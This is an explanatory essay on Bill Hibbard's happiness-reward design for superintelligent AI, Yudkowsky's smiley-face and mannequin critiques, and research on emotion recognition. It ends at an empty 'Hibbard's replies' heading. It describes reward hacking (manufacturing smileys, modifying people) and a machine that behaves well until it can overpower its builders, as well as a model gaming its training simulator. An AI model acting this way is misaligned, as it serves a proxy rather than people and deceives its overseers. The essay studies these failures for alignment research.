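# Rewarding Superintelligent Machines for Human Happiness: Bill Hibbard's Design, His Draft Regulation and Their Critics

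## The proposal and the ideas behind it

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines more intelligent than humans should have one innate emotion, love for all humans, and that the law should require their builders to install it. Engineers would build this love by having the machine learn its behaviour from a reward, a number that rises when people are happy and falls when they are unhappy. Hibbard was working on what researchers now call value alignment, the problem of giving an AI system values that match those of the people it affects.

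Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, became the proposal's main critic. His best-known objection is that the machine Hibbard proposed might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. His institute also expected any regulation of AI to be unworkable. Hibbard accepted neither point, but in 2012 he admitted a different error in his design, which was that the machine could raise its reward by modifying people. The exchange is still used as a teaching case. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells it alongside the legend of King Midas to show how hard it is to write down human values.

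### The 2001 column

Hibbard (2001) set out the idea in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page article in a column of the magazine *Computer Graphics* that normally covered data visualization. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had just given a popular conference talk predicting intelligent machines in about 30 years, but Hibbard thought 100 years more likely. He had little doubt that such machines would be built, because biologists keep finding correlations between brain activity and mental behaviour. He reasoned that if minds have physical explanations, people will eventually learn how to build them.

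Hibbard saw the danger as social. The highest human IQ on record is about 200, only twice the average, whereas the largest computer may have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. He expected artificial minds to vary as computers do. He also expected very few of them at the top, because the value of a network grows roughly with the square of the number of people on it, which favours monopolies. One machine, or a handful, would then hold conversations with billions of people at once. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, a conference paper from the following year, he proposed measuring a mind by how many people it can know well, which for a human is about 200. To him, "the real threat" was a machine that knew billions of people and could manipulate society in ways no human would understand.

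Hibbard's remedy starts with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire this ability into a far more intelligent machine, as the reward from which it learns everything it does. That machine also learns to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions count as rewards too, perhaps along with measures such as health and wealth. In the column, Hibbard warned that average happiness alone would be a dangerous target, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise it. A machine with a built-in desire for human company might force itself on people, so he suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it.

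Above all, Hibbard wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest, or in his word, no ego. He knew it would still develop some self-interest, since a machine that serves people better when its predictions improve will learn to improve its predictions. In the 2002 paper he judged such derived interests safe because they stay subordinate to human ones. That judgment was too quick, because a goal that is harmless in itself can still make harmful steps useful. Hibbard (2015) devotes a chapter of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* to this problem. His example, taken from Yudkowsky's warnings, is a chess machine that dismantles human infrastructure to build itself more circuits.

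The column's legal proposal is much less detailed, with no wording for a law and no test that an inspector could apply. The computer scientist Bill Joy had called for a ban on intelligent machines, and Hibbard answered that voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work. He thought they would support rules on how the machines are built, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He wanted the same condition to apply to people who might one day move their own minds into machines.

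### The working parts, with an example

Suppose a machine looks after one woman, Ruth, who lives alone. Each afternoon it can bring her cake or take her for a walk.

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial which behaviour brings the most reward over time. The reward is the number the machine tries to increase, here a score for Ruth's happiness. Hibbard often calls this number an emotion or a reinforcement value. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he said the framework attracted him because it separates an AI's motives from its means. The way happiness is scored can stay fixed while the machine learns better ways of raising the score.

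To produce the score, Hibbard proposes a recogniser, a program trained by supervised learning to identify humans and judge whether they are happy. In supervised learning, people label a large set of examples, such as recordings of faces and voices marked "happy" or "unhappy", and the program adjusts itself until its labels agree with theirs. It can then label recordings that nobody has marked. If the builders freeze the recogniser and install it as the source of the reward, the reward is a hard-wired value, and the machine never relearns what counts as happy.

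Ruth is cheerful on Thursday. On Wednesday she had a walk, a call from her sister and a new prescription. Working out which of these caused her good mood is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the delay between cause and reward grows. Neuroscientists have identified a mechanism in animal brains that solves it when delays are short and predictable. For long delays, Hibbard proposed simulation. A brain or machine that can simulate Wednesday and Thursday in quick succession shortens the delay between them enough for the simple mechanism to work. He also argued that consciousness evolved as this simulator, but that is speculation about brains, and the machine design does not depend on it.

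The simulator is the machine's world model, its learned representation of cause and effect. Hibbard's 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, proposed training this model with a separate reward for accurate predictions. Human happiness would remain the only reward for the machine's behaviour in the world.

Suppose the model predicts the happiness scores below. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. If it is 0.9, tomorrow's score is multiplied by 0.9 and the next day's by 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

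| Action | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total at 0.9 | Total at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9.42 | 6.48 |
| Walk | 3 | 5 | 5 | 11.55 | 4.20 |

With the same reward and the same model, a patient machine (one with a discount factor above about 0.62) takes Ruth for a walk, while a less patient one brings cake. Hibbard wanted powerful machines to weight the long term heavily because they would otherwise learn to supply immediate pleasure even when it led to unhappiness later.

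Predictions are also uncertain. If rain would cut the walk's score to 1 on each day, a wet walk totals 2.71 at a discount factor of 0.9. With a 20 per cent chance of rain, the walk's expected total is 0.8 × 11.55 + 0.2 × 2.71, or 9.78, which is still higher than the cake's. With a 30 per cent chance, it falls to 8.90, which is lower than the cake's. So a change in the world model can change what the machine does without changing its motive.

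A utility function generalises all this. It is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent (the machine, considered as a thing that acts) tries to make as high as it can. In his later book Hibbard writes the agent's calculation as two equations:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max<sub>a</sub> v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ<sub>o</sub> ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here h is the history so far, meaning everything the machine has done and observed, u(h) is the utility of that history, and γ is the discount factor. The world model supplies ρ(o | ha), the probability of observing o if the machine takes action a after history h. The first equation takes the best available action and adds its discounted value to the utility of the present history. The second averages over what might happen after an action, as the rain calculation did. The agent alternates between the two equations as it looks further ahead,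 much as a chess player considers move and reply. In this general form the utility depends on what the machine has observed, so a camera feed that shows Ruth happy counts for as much as Ruth actually being happy.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences among gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. Two of these are completeness (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Hibbard concludes that engineers lose nothing by describing an AI with a utility function, since an agent whose preferences don't meet the conditions will sometimes be unable to choose. The theorem does not determine which utilities engineers should assign to outcomes.

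### Motives in place of laws

The obvious alternative in 2001 was a set of rules, and the most famous set was the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his robots in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others.

Hibbard objects that such laws are inevitably ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. In his later book, he gives the example of a robot policeman who sees a hitman aim at a victim. The first law forbids both shooting the hitman and standing by. Hibbard resolves the conflict by assigning a value to each of nine possible outcomes, including 1.0 if nobody is shot, 0.8 if the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, and 0.2 if the victim dies and the hitman is unhurt. Weighted by his estimates of how likely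 each outcome is, these values give shooting a score of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

Somebody also has to judge whether a machine has kept its laws. Hibbard argued in the 2002 paper that letting the machine judge itself provides no safeguard, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. A more intelligent mind would also be better than its judges at finding gaps in the wording, and in the column he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He compared the approach to expert systems, AI programs that ran on hand-written rules and coped badly with anything their programmers had not foreseen.

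His remaining reason, probably the strongest, concerns learning. An intelligent machine has to learn, and to do so it needs some value that marks one result as better than another. If its builder writes only laws, the machine will still have such a value, and Hibbard expected the owner to supply it. A corporation would supply profit, and a government would supply political and military power. The laws would then work against the machine's motive, whereas with a well-chosen reward the machine would learn to behave well. Hibbard (2005) points out in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that people have to live with the competitive motives evolution gave them, but can design a machine's motives.

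This is a good case against relying on rules, but a weaker one for the particular reward Hibbard chose. The numbers in the hitman example resolve the conflict only because he had already decided that the victim's life should count for more than the hitman's. Replacing Asimov's laws with a reward also doesn't remove their ambiguity. The plots of Asimov's later stories depended on robots having a wrong definition of "human", and Hibbard's recogniser needs definitions of both "human" and "happy". The machine would learn these from examples, whereas a legislator would have to spell them out. Heylighen's analysis gives some support for learning from examples, since he argues that most human values are implicit and that people cannot state them fully enough to program. However, he thinks the same of any single measure of value, which would include happiness.

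Oddly, Hibbard argued against laws and then asked for one. He would answer that the law binds the builders, who are human and whom human courts can judge. But in an interview with Muehlhauser (2015), *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that armies of lawyers, helped by AI, would fight over the meaning of any such statute.

### The people and the sequence of events

Hibbard spent his career at Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, where he was principal author of several open-source programs for visualizing scientific data. He had worried about machine intelligence since taking a course on it in 1969. His book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) expands on the column, and its table of contents follows the same argument: humans will create superintelligent machines, the machines must love all humans, and humans may eventually become such machines themselves.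 He told Muehlhauser that the book's central point was that the public needs education about machines above human level and control over them. He has always considered the political risks of AI larger than the technical ones.

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000. Yudkowsky was a research fellow there, and the institute aimed for what it called Friendly AI, an advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay so. Much of the argument with Hibbard took place on two mailing lists, AGI (short for artificial general intelligence) and SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"). SL4 started in February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Its members discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, and Yudkowsky described them as preferring advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

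The main events run as follows.

- **2001.** Hibbard publishes the column in February. In April he puts out a draft of the book under the title *Götterdämmerung*.
- **2002.** The book appears, as does the paper on emotions and laws.
- **2003.** On 9 May Hibbard posts his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to both lists. Yudkowsky challenges him to name one specific, enforceable regulation, and Hibbard drafts one.
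- **2004.** In the symposium paper Hibbard drops the hard-wired recogniser in favour of one that keeps learning.
- **2006.** Yudkowsky circulates a draft chapter on AI risk that cites the column as an example of technical failure. The two debate it online.
- **2008.** Yudkowsky's chapter comes out in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and he attacks the column again in the essay *Magical Categories*. Hibbard restates his proposal with "long-term life satisfaction", a person's lasting contentment with their life, as the thing to value.
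- **2012.** In September Hibbard, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, withdraws the design and names a new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, as its replacement. By Hibbard's own dated list of his writings, the Singularity Institute gave that paper its prize for the best work on AI safety in December, the same month he became a research associate there.
- **2014.** Hibbard releases *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* free online, partly because the publisher of the 2002 book was charging more than $100 a copy. The 2015 edition gives two affiliations on its title page, the University of Wisconsin and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

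## How a machine would learn to recognise happiness

Hibbard's machine learns to do whatever raises its recogniser's score, so a mistake in the recogniser becomes a mistake in the machine's purpose. In the 2002 paper, Hibbard wrote that learning to recognise happiness "should not be difficult" even for relatively simple machines, but he later revised the recogniser twice. Psychologists have since found that expressions are a poorer guide to feelings than he assumed, although engineers have had some success in training machines on people's reactions.

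### The hard-wired recogniser of 2001

The column does not specify who would label the recordings of faces, voices and body language used to train the recogniser. In the 2003 argument on SL4, Yudkowsky quoted a version that assigned this task to "human behavior experts". The recogniser needs no wider intelligence, so the builders could train and test it long before they had a machine powerful enough to do harm with it.

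Hibbard compared the hard-wired reward to the innate feelings people have about food, warmth and danger. Just as a newborn doesn't have to learn that hunger is bad, a machine with a built-in recogniser wouldn't have to learn that a miserable face is bad. It would learn nearly everything else, at first from human teachers. Hibbard expected it to be a good student, because it would value its teachers' happiness and so try to please them. He said the teachers should be sane people of good will, since the machine would have to learn how to balance one person's interests against another's.

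The machine's forecasts of happiness would also count as reward. Hibbard's model for these forecasts was investors' use of learning programs to predict the prices of securities. A machine rewarded for its own forecasts could increase its reward by making them too optimistic. The 2004 paper's separate reward for accuracy helps with this problem, because the part of the machine that makes the forecasts gains nothing by inflating them.

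In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) defended building a superintelligence's whole morality on smiles and tones of voice by comparing the machine to a baby. A baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As it learns about her and the world, those simple values become attached to a richer picture of who she is. Hibbard thought any truly intelligent machine would develop in the same way and come to connect happiness with family life, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness or drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice had never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

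The comparison hides the difference between learning what causes a reward and changing what is rewarded. A machine with a good world model can discover that friendships make Ruth smile, and it will then encourage them. But it values them only as causes of smiles, because the recogniser still scores the smile. If the machine found an easier way to make her smile, the reward would give it no reason to prefer friendships. Hibbard's love for his wife presumably doesn't work like that, because his values grew as he got to know her, whereas a hard-wired recogniser stays as its builders installed it.

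### Letting the recogniser go on learning

In the 2004 symposium paper, Hibbard kept happiness as the reward but let its definition change. He divided the machine's learning processes into two groups. One group identifies humans and judges how happy they are, and it earns reward when "the currently recognized set of humans" agrees with it. The other group controls what the machine does, and it earns reward when the first group reports that people are happy. The first group therefore earns no reward for rating someone as happy when other people can see that she isn't.

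Suppose an operation leaves Ruth with a flat electronic voice. A recogniser that had learned only from natural voices might rate her as gloomy for the rest of her life, and the machine would keep trying to cheer her up even though she was content. Under the 2004 design, her sister and neighbours, whom the machine already recognises as human, would disagree with the rating, and the recogniser would adjust until it could recognise when Ruth was joking despite her flat voice.

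Hibbard had such cases in mind. In 2004 he argued that a recogniser able to change would be safer because the world keeps changing, especially once intelligent machines influence it. A year later he added that biological and prosthetic technology would alter people themselves. He also observed that people never stop relearning one another's expressions, so a machine whose values depend on expressions should do the same.

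Hibbard spelled out the change in June 2006, when Yudkowsky's draft chapter quoted the 2001 version. In his first message in *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) said he had "moved beyond" hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the newer papers. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that he saw "no relevant difference" between the designs. Two days after his first message, Hibbard (2006) said he repudiated the hard-wired version.

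Hibbard conceded less than the word "repudiate" suggests. He wasn't sure that a hard-wired recogniser would end in disaster. He thought a superintelligence might work out that people would be happier if they could take on other physical forms and still count as human, and might then modify itself or build a better replacement. He reasoned that if the machine was going to relearn anyway, its builders should include relearning from the start. The conclusion is sensible, but his reasoning is doubtful. A machine with a hard-wired recogniser would judge its plans by that recogniser, which might not register people in unfamiliar bodies as human. The machine could just as easily discourage people from changing their bodies.

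The next day Hibbard (2006) also widened the evidence, in reply to someone on the list who had objected that a machine whose only goal was to make people happy would ignore what they say they want. He wrote that what people say is a very important part of how they express emotion, and that "the whole way they live" is another. By then the recogniser had to judge whether a person had love, meaningful work and good conversation in their life. This was a far bigger task than in 2001, and a simple machine trained on faces could hardly do it.

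Relearning also has a weakness that Hibbard didn't discuss. Only people the machine already recognises can correct it. Suppose it recognises 95 of a town's 100 residents. If the 95 insist that the other five are people too, the machine will learn to recognise them. If they don't, perhaps because the five have altered their bodies in some unpopular way, the five can't correct the machine themselves, and their misery won't affect its rewards. Hibbard regarded xenophobia as part of human nature, so his own views give reason for this worry. He expected machines that value everyone's happiness to reduce xenophobia, but such a machine would be working only for the people it already counted as human.

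*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) gives the final wording. Superintelligent minds would learn to classify "humans and other minds", and their emotions, by the general consensus of how humans classify them. They would continually relearn these classifications and be rewarded for agreeing with the consensus. This would include uploaded or artificial minds if most people would include them. A general consensus should also be harder to control than the opinion of a few teachers. But it reflects how people appear to others, and a person may know something about their own happiness that everyone else has missed.

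### How much expressions reveal

A machine that reads faces can misjudge how the muscles have moved, or judge the movement correctly but infer the wrong feeling from it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on both problems.

Researchers describe facial movement with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle actions such as raising the cheeks or pulling up the corners of the lips. On well-lit laboratory photographs of posed faces seen from the front, software agreed with expert human coders more than 90 per cent of the time. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images and then coded everyday pictures taken in less controlled conditions. Accuracy fell below 83 per cent, and a combined score from 0 to 1, which penalises both missed movements and false alarms, fell below 0.65. These figures are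 old, and Barrett and colleagues expected the software to improve.

Better software won't help if faces don't show what people feel. The largest analysis in the review pools 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The experimenters provoked an emotion, for instance with a film clip, and checked whether the expected facial configuration appeared. On average it appeared in only 22 per cent of the episodes, and the figure didn't exceed 35 per cent for any emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Expressions therefore carry some information about feelings, but people usually feel an emotion without making the expected face.

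People also make the facial expression of an emotion without feeling it. Many psychologists have treated the Duchenne smile, which lifts the mouth and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 smiled this way in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Interaction with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

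A recogniser's accuracy depends on how often people smile when they aren't happy, as well as how often they smile when they are. Say Ruth is happy half the time and smiles in 35 per cent of her happy hours. If she also smiles out of politeness in 15 per cent of her other hours, there is a 70 per cent chance that she is happy when she smiles. If she smiles politely in 30 per cent of those other hours, the chance drops to 54 per cent, little better than a coin toss. Most of the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed don't report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion, so nobody can do this calculation properly for real people.

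A machine that lived with Ruth for years could average over thousands of smiles, which would largely cancel random errors but not a steady bias. If she always smiles for whoever is looking after her, even when she is unhappy, more observations of the same kind only make the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

Scientists have no independent measure of how a person really feels against which to check their expressions. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and patterns of brain activity that seem to identify an emotion in one study do not reappear in the next. Researchers mostly rely on asking people how they feel or on the judgement of observers. Barrett and colleagues conclude that every link between face and emotion found in an experiment must "reflect human consensus", meaning agreement among participants, scientists and onlookers.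 In 2008 Hibbard chose something very close to this consensus as the recogniser's target. In his 2006 messages he had asked critics to assume a machine that recognises emotions as accurately as any human. That assumption guarantees less than it seems to, because humans aren't especially accurate and accuracy is itself judged by human agreement.

The consensus isn't universal either. When researchers asked the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, to name the emotion in photographs of posed faces, 44 per cent called the smiling face happy, which is better than chance but far from unanimous. In a comparable test with photographs of spontaneous expressions, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea didn't connect smiles with happiness more often than chance would predict. They also interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks call fearful as a threat to attack. Studies find much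 higher agreement when people pick from a short list of emotion words, partly because the list rules out answers such as "determined" or "puzzled". A company that collected its labels with a drop-down menu would therefore find high agreement partly because of the menu.

Some evidence favours Hibbard's recogniser. It only has to tell happy from unhappy, and people in several small-scale societies could distinguish pleasant from unpleasant expressions even when they couldn't name the emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and found that happiness was one of only three emotions, out of 13, that they portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. People who rated the photographs changed their judgements when they also read the scenarios, so a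 recogniser that knows the situation should do better than one that sees only a face.

Some psychologists are more optimistic about expressions in general. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* describes a companion article in which Alan Cowen and colleagues argue that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body together, and that large-scale machine learning could map them. In a later experiment, reported in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers applied neural networks to 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Hibbard always wanted to include voices and body language as well as faces, so his recogniser needs this kind of research. It could give the machine better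 information, though any individual smile would still be unreliable evidence of happiness.

### Training machines on people's reactions

Engineers can use people's reactions as feedback without settling the science of emotion, as long as the signal is right more often than it is wrong about the task in hand. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, built a system with much the same parts as Hibbard's 2001 design. They hoped for a similar benefit, suggesting that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests.

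The researchers started with Sketch RNN, a program that draws everyday things such as cats and crabs from a string of 128 numbers. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 sketches while a ready-made network measured their facial expressions. Ratings rose with contentment and amusement (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55) and fell with sadness and frowning concentration. The researchers then used 28 people's webcams to record their reactions to 334 sketches. One network learned to predict the reaction from a sketch's 128 numbers, and another learned to change the numbers to improve the predicted reaction.

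In a blind test with 76 people, the retrained program's sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the original's. In another, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the retrained program's about 62 per cent of the time (2,843 to 1,770). The program had apparently learned that people smile more at cats with big smiling faces and whiskers.

The recordings also contained the confusions one would expect from Barrett and colleagues' work. Viewers smiled at the mere idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and one beamed at a scribble. Their expressions grew sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same face could mean different things early and late in a session. The signal was still usable because the setting was narrow, where the researchers knew what each person was looking at and wanted to answer only one question.

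Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, avoided labelling emotions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for collecting a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they cared about the outcome, but nobody told them to teach the taxi or react to it. A neural network then learned to infer from their facial and head movements which of the three events had just occurred. Each training example was labelled with the points the observer had just seen the taxi win or lose, rather than with a psychologist's opinion that a face looked happy.

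People find this hard. Six of the researchers watched recordings of the observers, with the meaning of the events hidden, and tried to rank the three events from best to worst. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, and only one clearly beat chance.

The network also beat chance on recordings that the researchers had kept out of its training. In a live trial with ten new observers, the taxi updated its estimates of the rewards as it watched their faces, and in nine sessions it earned more than a taxi moving at random would have. The researchers then applied the network to videos of people watching a robot arm sort rubbish for recycling. They pooled the reactions to rank eight of the arm's movement sequences. The ranking's correlation with the correct one was promising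 (tau = 0.70), but the test was very small.

Every observer in these trials was paying full attention to the machine. At home, Ruth would mostly react to her sister, the news or a sore knee, and the machine would have to work out which reactions were to its own behaviour. This is the credit assignment problem again, with a much noisier signal. Cui and colleagues also warned that someone who knows a system is learning from their face can fake expressions to manipulate it.

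### Other signals and simulated people

Later researchers have used signals other than facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) decoded people's brain signals and used them to reward a simulated robot arm for moving objects around obstacles. The arm learned much better than one given sparse rewards, and about as well as one given detailed rewards. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) trained a reward model for language models on implicit feedback from users, including their mouse and eye movements. This method's main practical drawback is that every new round of training requires real users to look at the model's latest answers.

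Hibbard's plan to reward predicted happiness offers a way round that, since a machine that can predict reactions doesn't need anyone present. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced the people entirely with a simulation. Their group at Tencent had a language model play a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, in 500 scenarios such as academic stress or a quarrel. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated person updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward was the score at the end of the conversation divided by 100.

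With this reward, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support. The share of conversations that left the simulated person with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. The best result came from a version that had to write out its reasoning before each reply; without that step, the same training method reached 61.7. Among the leading models of June 2025, since superseded, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79.9. The test measures how well a model lifts a simulated person's mood through text. This takes some skill at reading emotion, but the test doesn't include faces or voices.

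Wang and colleagues report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, so they aren't arbitrary. But by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the person in both training and testing, so a model could do well partly by learning which responses that simulator scores highly. The results on ordinary chat suggest that some of this happened. The retrained model scored 62.1, up from 37.8 before retraining but far behind GPT-4o's 80.9, although the two had scored almost the same on emotional support.

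## The smiley-face dispute: classifying cases unlike the training examples

A recogniser can judge people in ordinary rooms correctly and still misjudge objects that didn't exist when its builders trained it. A superintelligent machine would make many such objects. Yudkowsky based his main objection to Hibbard's design on this possibility, using mannequins as his example in 2003 and smiley faces in 2006. He and Hibbard never agreed on whether he had found a general problem or had only imagined a badly built machine.

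### The mannequins of 2003

On 29 May 2003 Hibbard posted his draft rule to SL4. The rule would give any powerful learning machine a single initial reward, human happiness, scored by a recogniser like the one from 2001. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this reward too, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply the next morning.

Suppose the machine that looks after Ruth can only cook and go for walks, so it can raise its score only by pleasing her. If it later gains a factory that builds things molecule by molecule, it can make small figures that smile, laugh and lean back as if content. If the recogniser scores each figure as a happy human, the machine can score higher by making many of them than by pleasing Ruth.

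Yudkowsky expected the machine to seem to work for as long as it couldn't replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. The builders at least have time while the machine lacks the power. But watching its behaviour won't expose a machine that has the power and is waiting, because it behaves just like a safe one. A reader commenting on *Magical Categories* argued that the smiles of a few programmers would be worth almost nothing to the machine compared with what it could manufacture later. If it understood this, it would behave well mainly to keep the programmers from interfering, and might even tell them that it had grasped the morality behind its training.

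Hibbard answered that a "tight stimulus-response loop" has nothing to do with intelligence, and that an intelligent mind would use its world model to promote people's happiness over the long term. But building quintillions of mannequins takes a lot of planning, so it is hardly a tight loop. A long-term outlook doesn't help either, because a mannequin that never tires or falls ill scores the same every day, which makes it more attractive to a machine with a high discount factor.

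Hibbard also argued, more convincingly, that Yudkowsky's argument works against any "grounded" definition of value, meaning one tied to something a machine can observe. He thought the Singularity Institute had avoided the problem only by leaving its own central goal ungrounded, so that a designer could interpret it in any way. This criticism of the institute may be fair, but it doesn't make the recogniser any safer.

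### The tanks and the smiley face

Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he circulated as a draft in June 2006, distinguishes two ways of failing to build a Friendly AI. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but doesn't do what they think it does. The chapter uses Hibbard's paragraph from 2001 as its example of a technical failure. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the book's editors wanted criticism of named people, and that Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. Yudkowsky would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

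The chapter introduces the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers want a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set and test it on the rest. It labels every test photograph correctly. When the Pentagon tries the network on its own photographs, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

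Yudkowsky says in a footnote that this story may be apocryphal and that he could find no first-hand report of it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, calls it a parable and cites a 1992 telling by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. It still illustrates what testing can miss. The researchers sensibly held back half of their photographs for testing, which would have exposed a network that had merely memorised its examples, but not a coincidence that ran through the whole batch.

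Yudkowsky then asks whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. He asks whether a superintelligence rewarded by that network would, in that case, tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. During development the machine can produce smiles only by doing what its makers want, but once it has its own molecular factories, it can make anything the network classifies as a smile.

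The smiley made the objection famous, but a mannequin that laughs and moves is a better example. Hibbard's recogniser was supposed to use voices and body language as well as faces, so the mannequin is much harder to exclude than the smiley, which has no voice or body language.

### One set of labels, two rules

Yudkowsky gave his most careful version of the argument on 12 June 2006, in a message that Hibbard keeps on his website. He imagines an AI that learns from 15 labelled items early on and encounters 18 new ones after becoming superintelligent. The builders want a rule like "a smiling person", but a rival rule might be "an upturned curve below two eyes".

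| Items | Label given | "A smiling person" | "An upturned curve below two eyes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: 6 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 1 car | No | No | No |
| New: 2 smiles | None | Yes | Yes |
| New: 3 smileys | None | No | Yes |
| New: 3 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 3 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | None | No | No |

Both rules fit all 15 training items, and they give the same answer on 15 of the 18 new ones. They differ on the other three, the smileys, which the builders never labelled. If the builders had held back some of the training items as a test, both rules would have passed.

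Those training items also allow a cruder mistake. They include no frowning people, so the rule "any human face" fits them too, and it would count Ruth as happy while she was crying. When Yudkowsky reused the example in *Magical Categories*, he replaced the dogs with frowns, which rules out this mistake but still allows smileys to count as happy. The builders could add smileys labelled "no", but they would then have to think of the next case. The essay suggests a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face, or a tiny artificial agent with its happiness counter set to an enormous number.

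Hibbard had said nobody should assume that a recogniser would be unable to make distinctions people find trivial. Yudkowsky replied that distinguishing two things is different from classifying them. A computer can tell whether two photographs differ by comparing their pixels alone. To decide whether a photograph belongs with the smiles, it also needs information about the category's purpose, which the pixels don't contain. Yudkowsky illustrated this by reversing the tank story. If the army had wanted a detector of cloudy days and had supplied the same photographs with the same labels, a network that learned to spot tanks would have looked stupid.

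Whether something counts as a smile can also depend on the purpose of the classification. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only an image in paint. Yudkowsky later pointed out that the smile of a person with a badly burned face also looks unlike the training examples. A superintelligence would notice that both the burned face and the smiley are unusual, but that wouldn't tell it which one to count as a smile.

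Labelled examples alone can't determine how to classify an unlabelled case. A strip of three pixels, each black or white, has 2³ = 8 possible patterns, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting those patterns into "yes" and "no". Labelling five of the patterns eliminates all but 2³ = 8 rules. For each unlabelled pattern, four of the remaining rules give "yes" and four give "no". Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, which allows 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. The number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of that number.

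Something other than the labels therefore has to determine which of the fitting rules the machine learns. Researchers call this inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, such as simpler ones. Yudkowsky worried that a machine's bias might not match the one that people use without noticing. Some critics now reply that the number of fitting rules is irrelevant, because real neural networks don't pick rules at random and generalise much better than that number would suggest. They are right that the count can't be used to predict how any particular network will behave. If it could, it would also prove that no network could learn to recognise a cat. The count shows only that the classification of unfamiliar cases depends on the learner as well as on the examples.

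### Hibbard's replies

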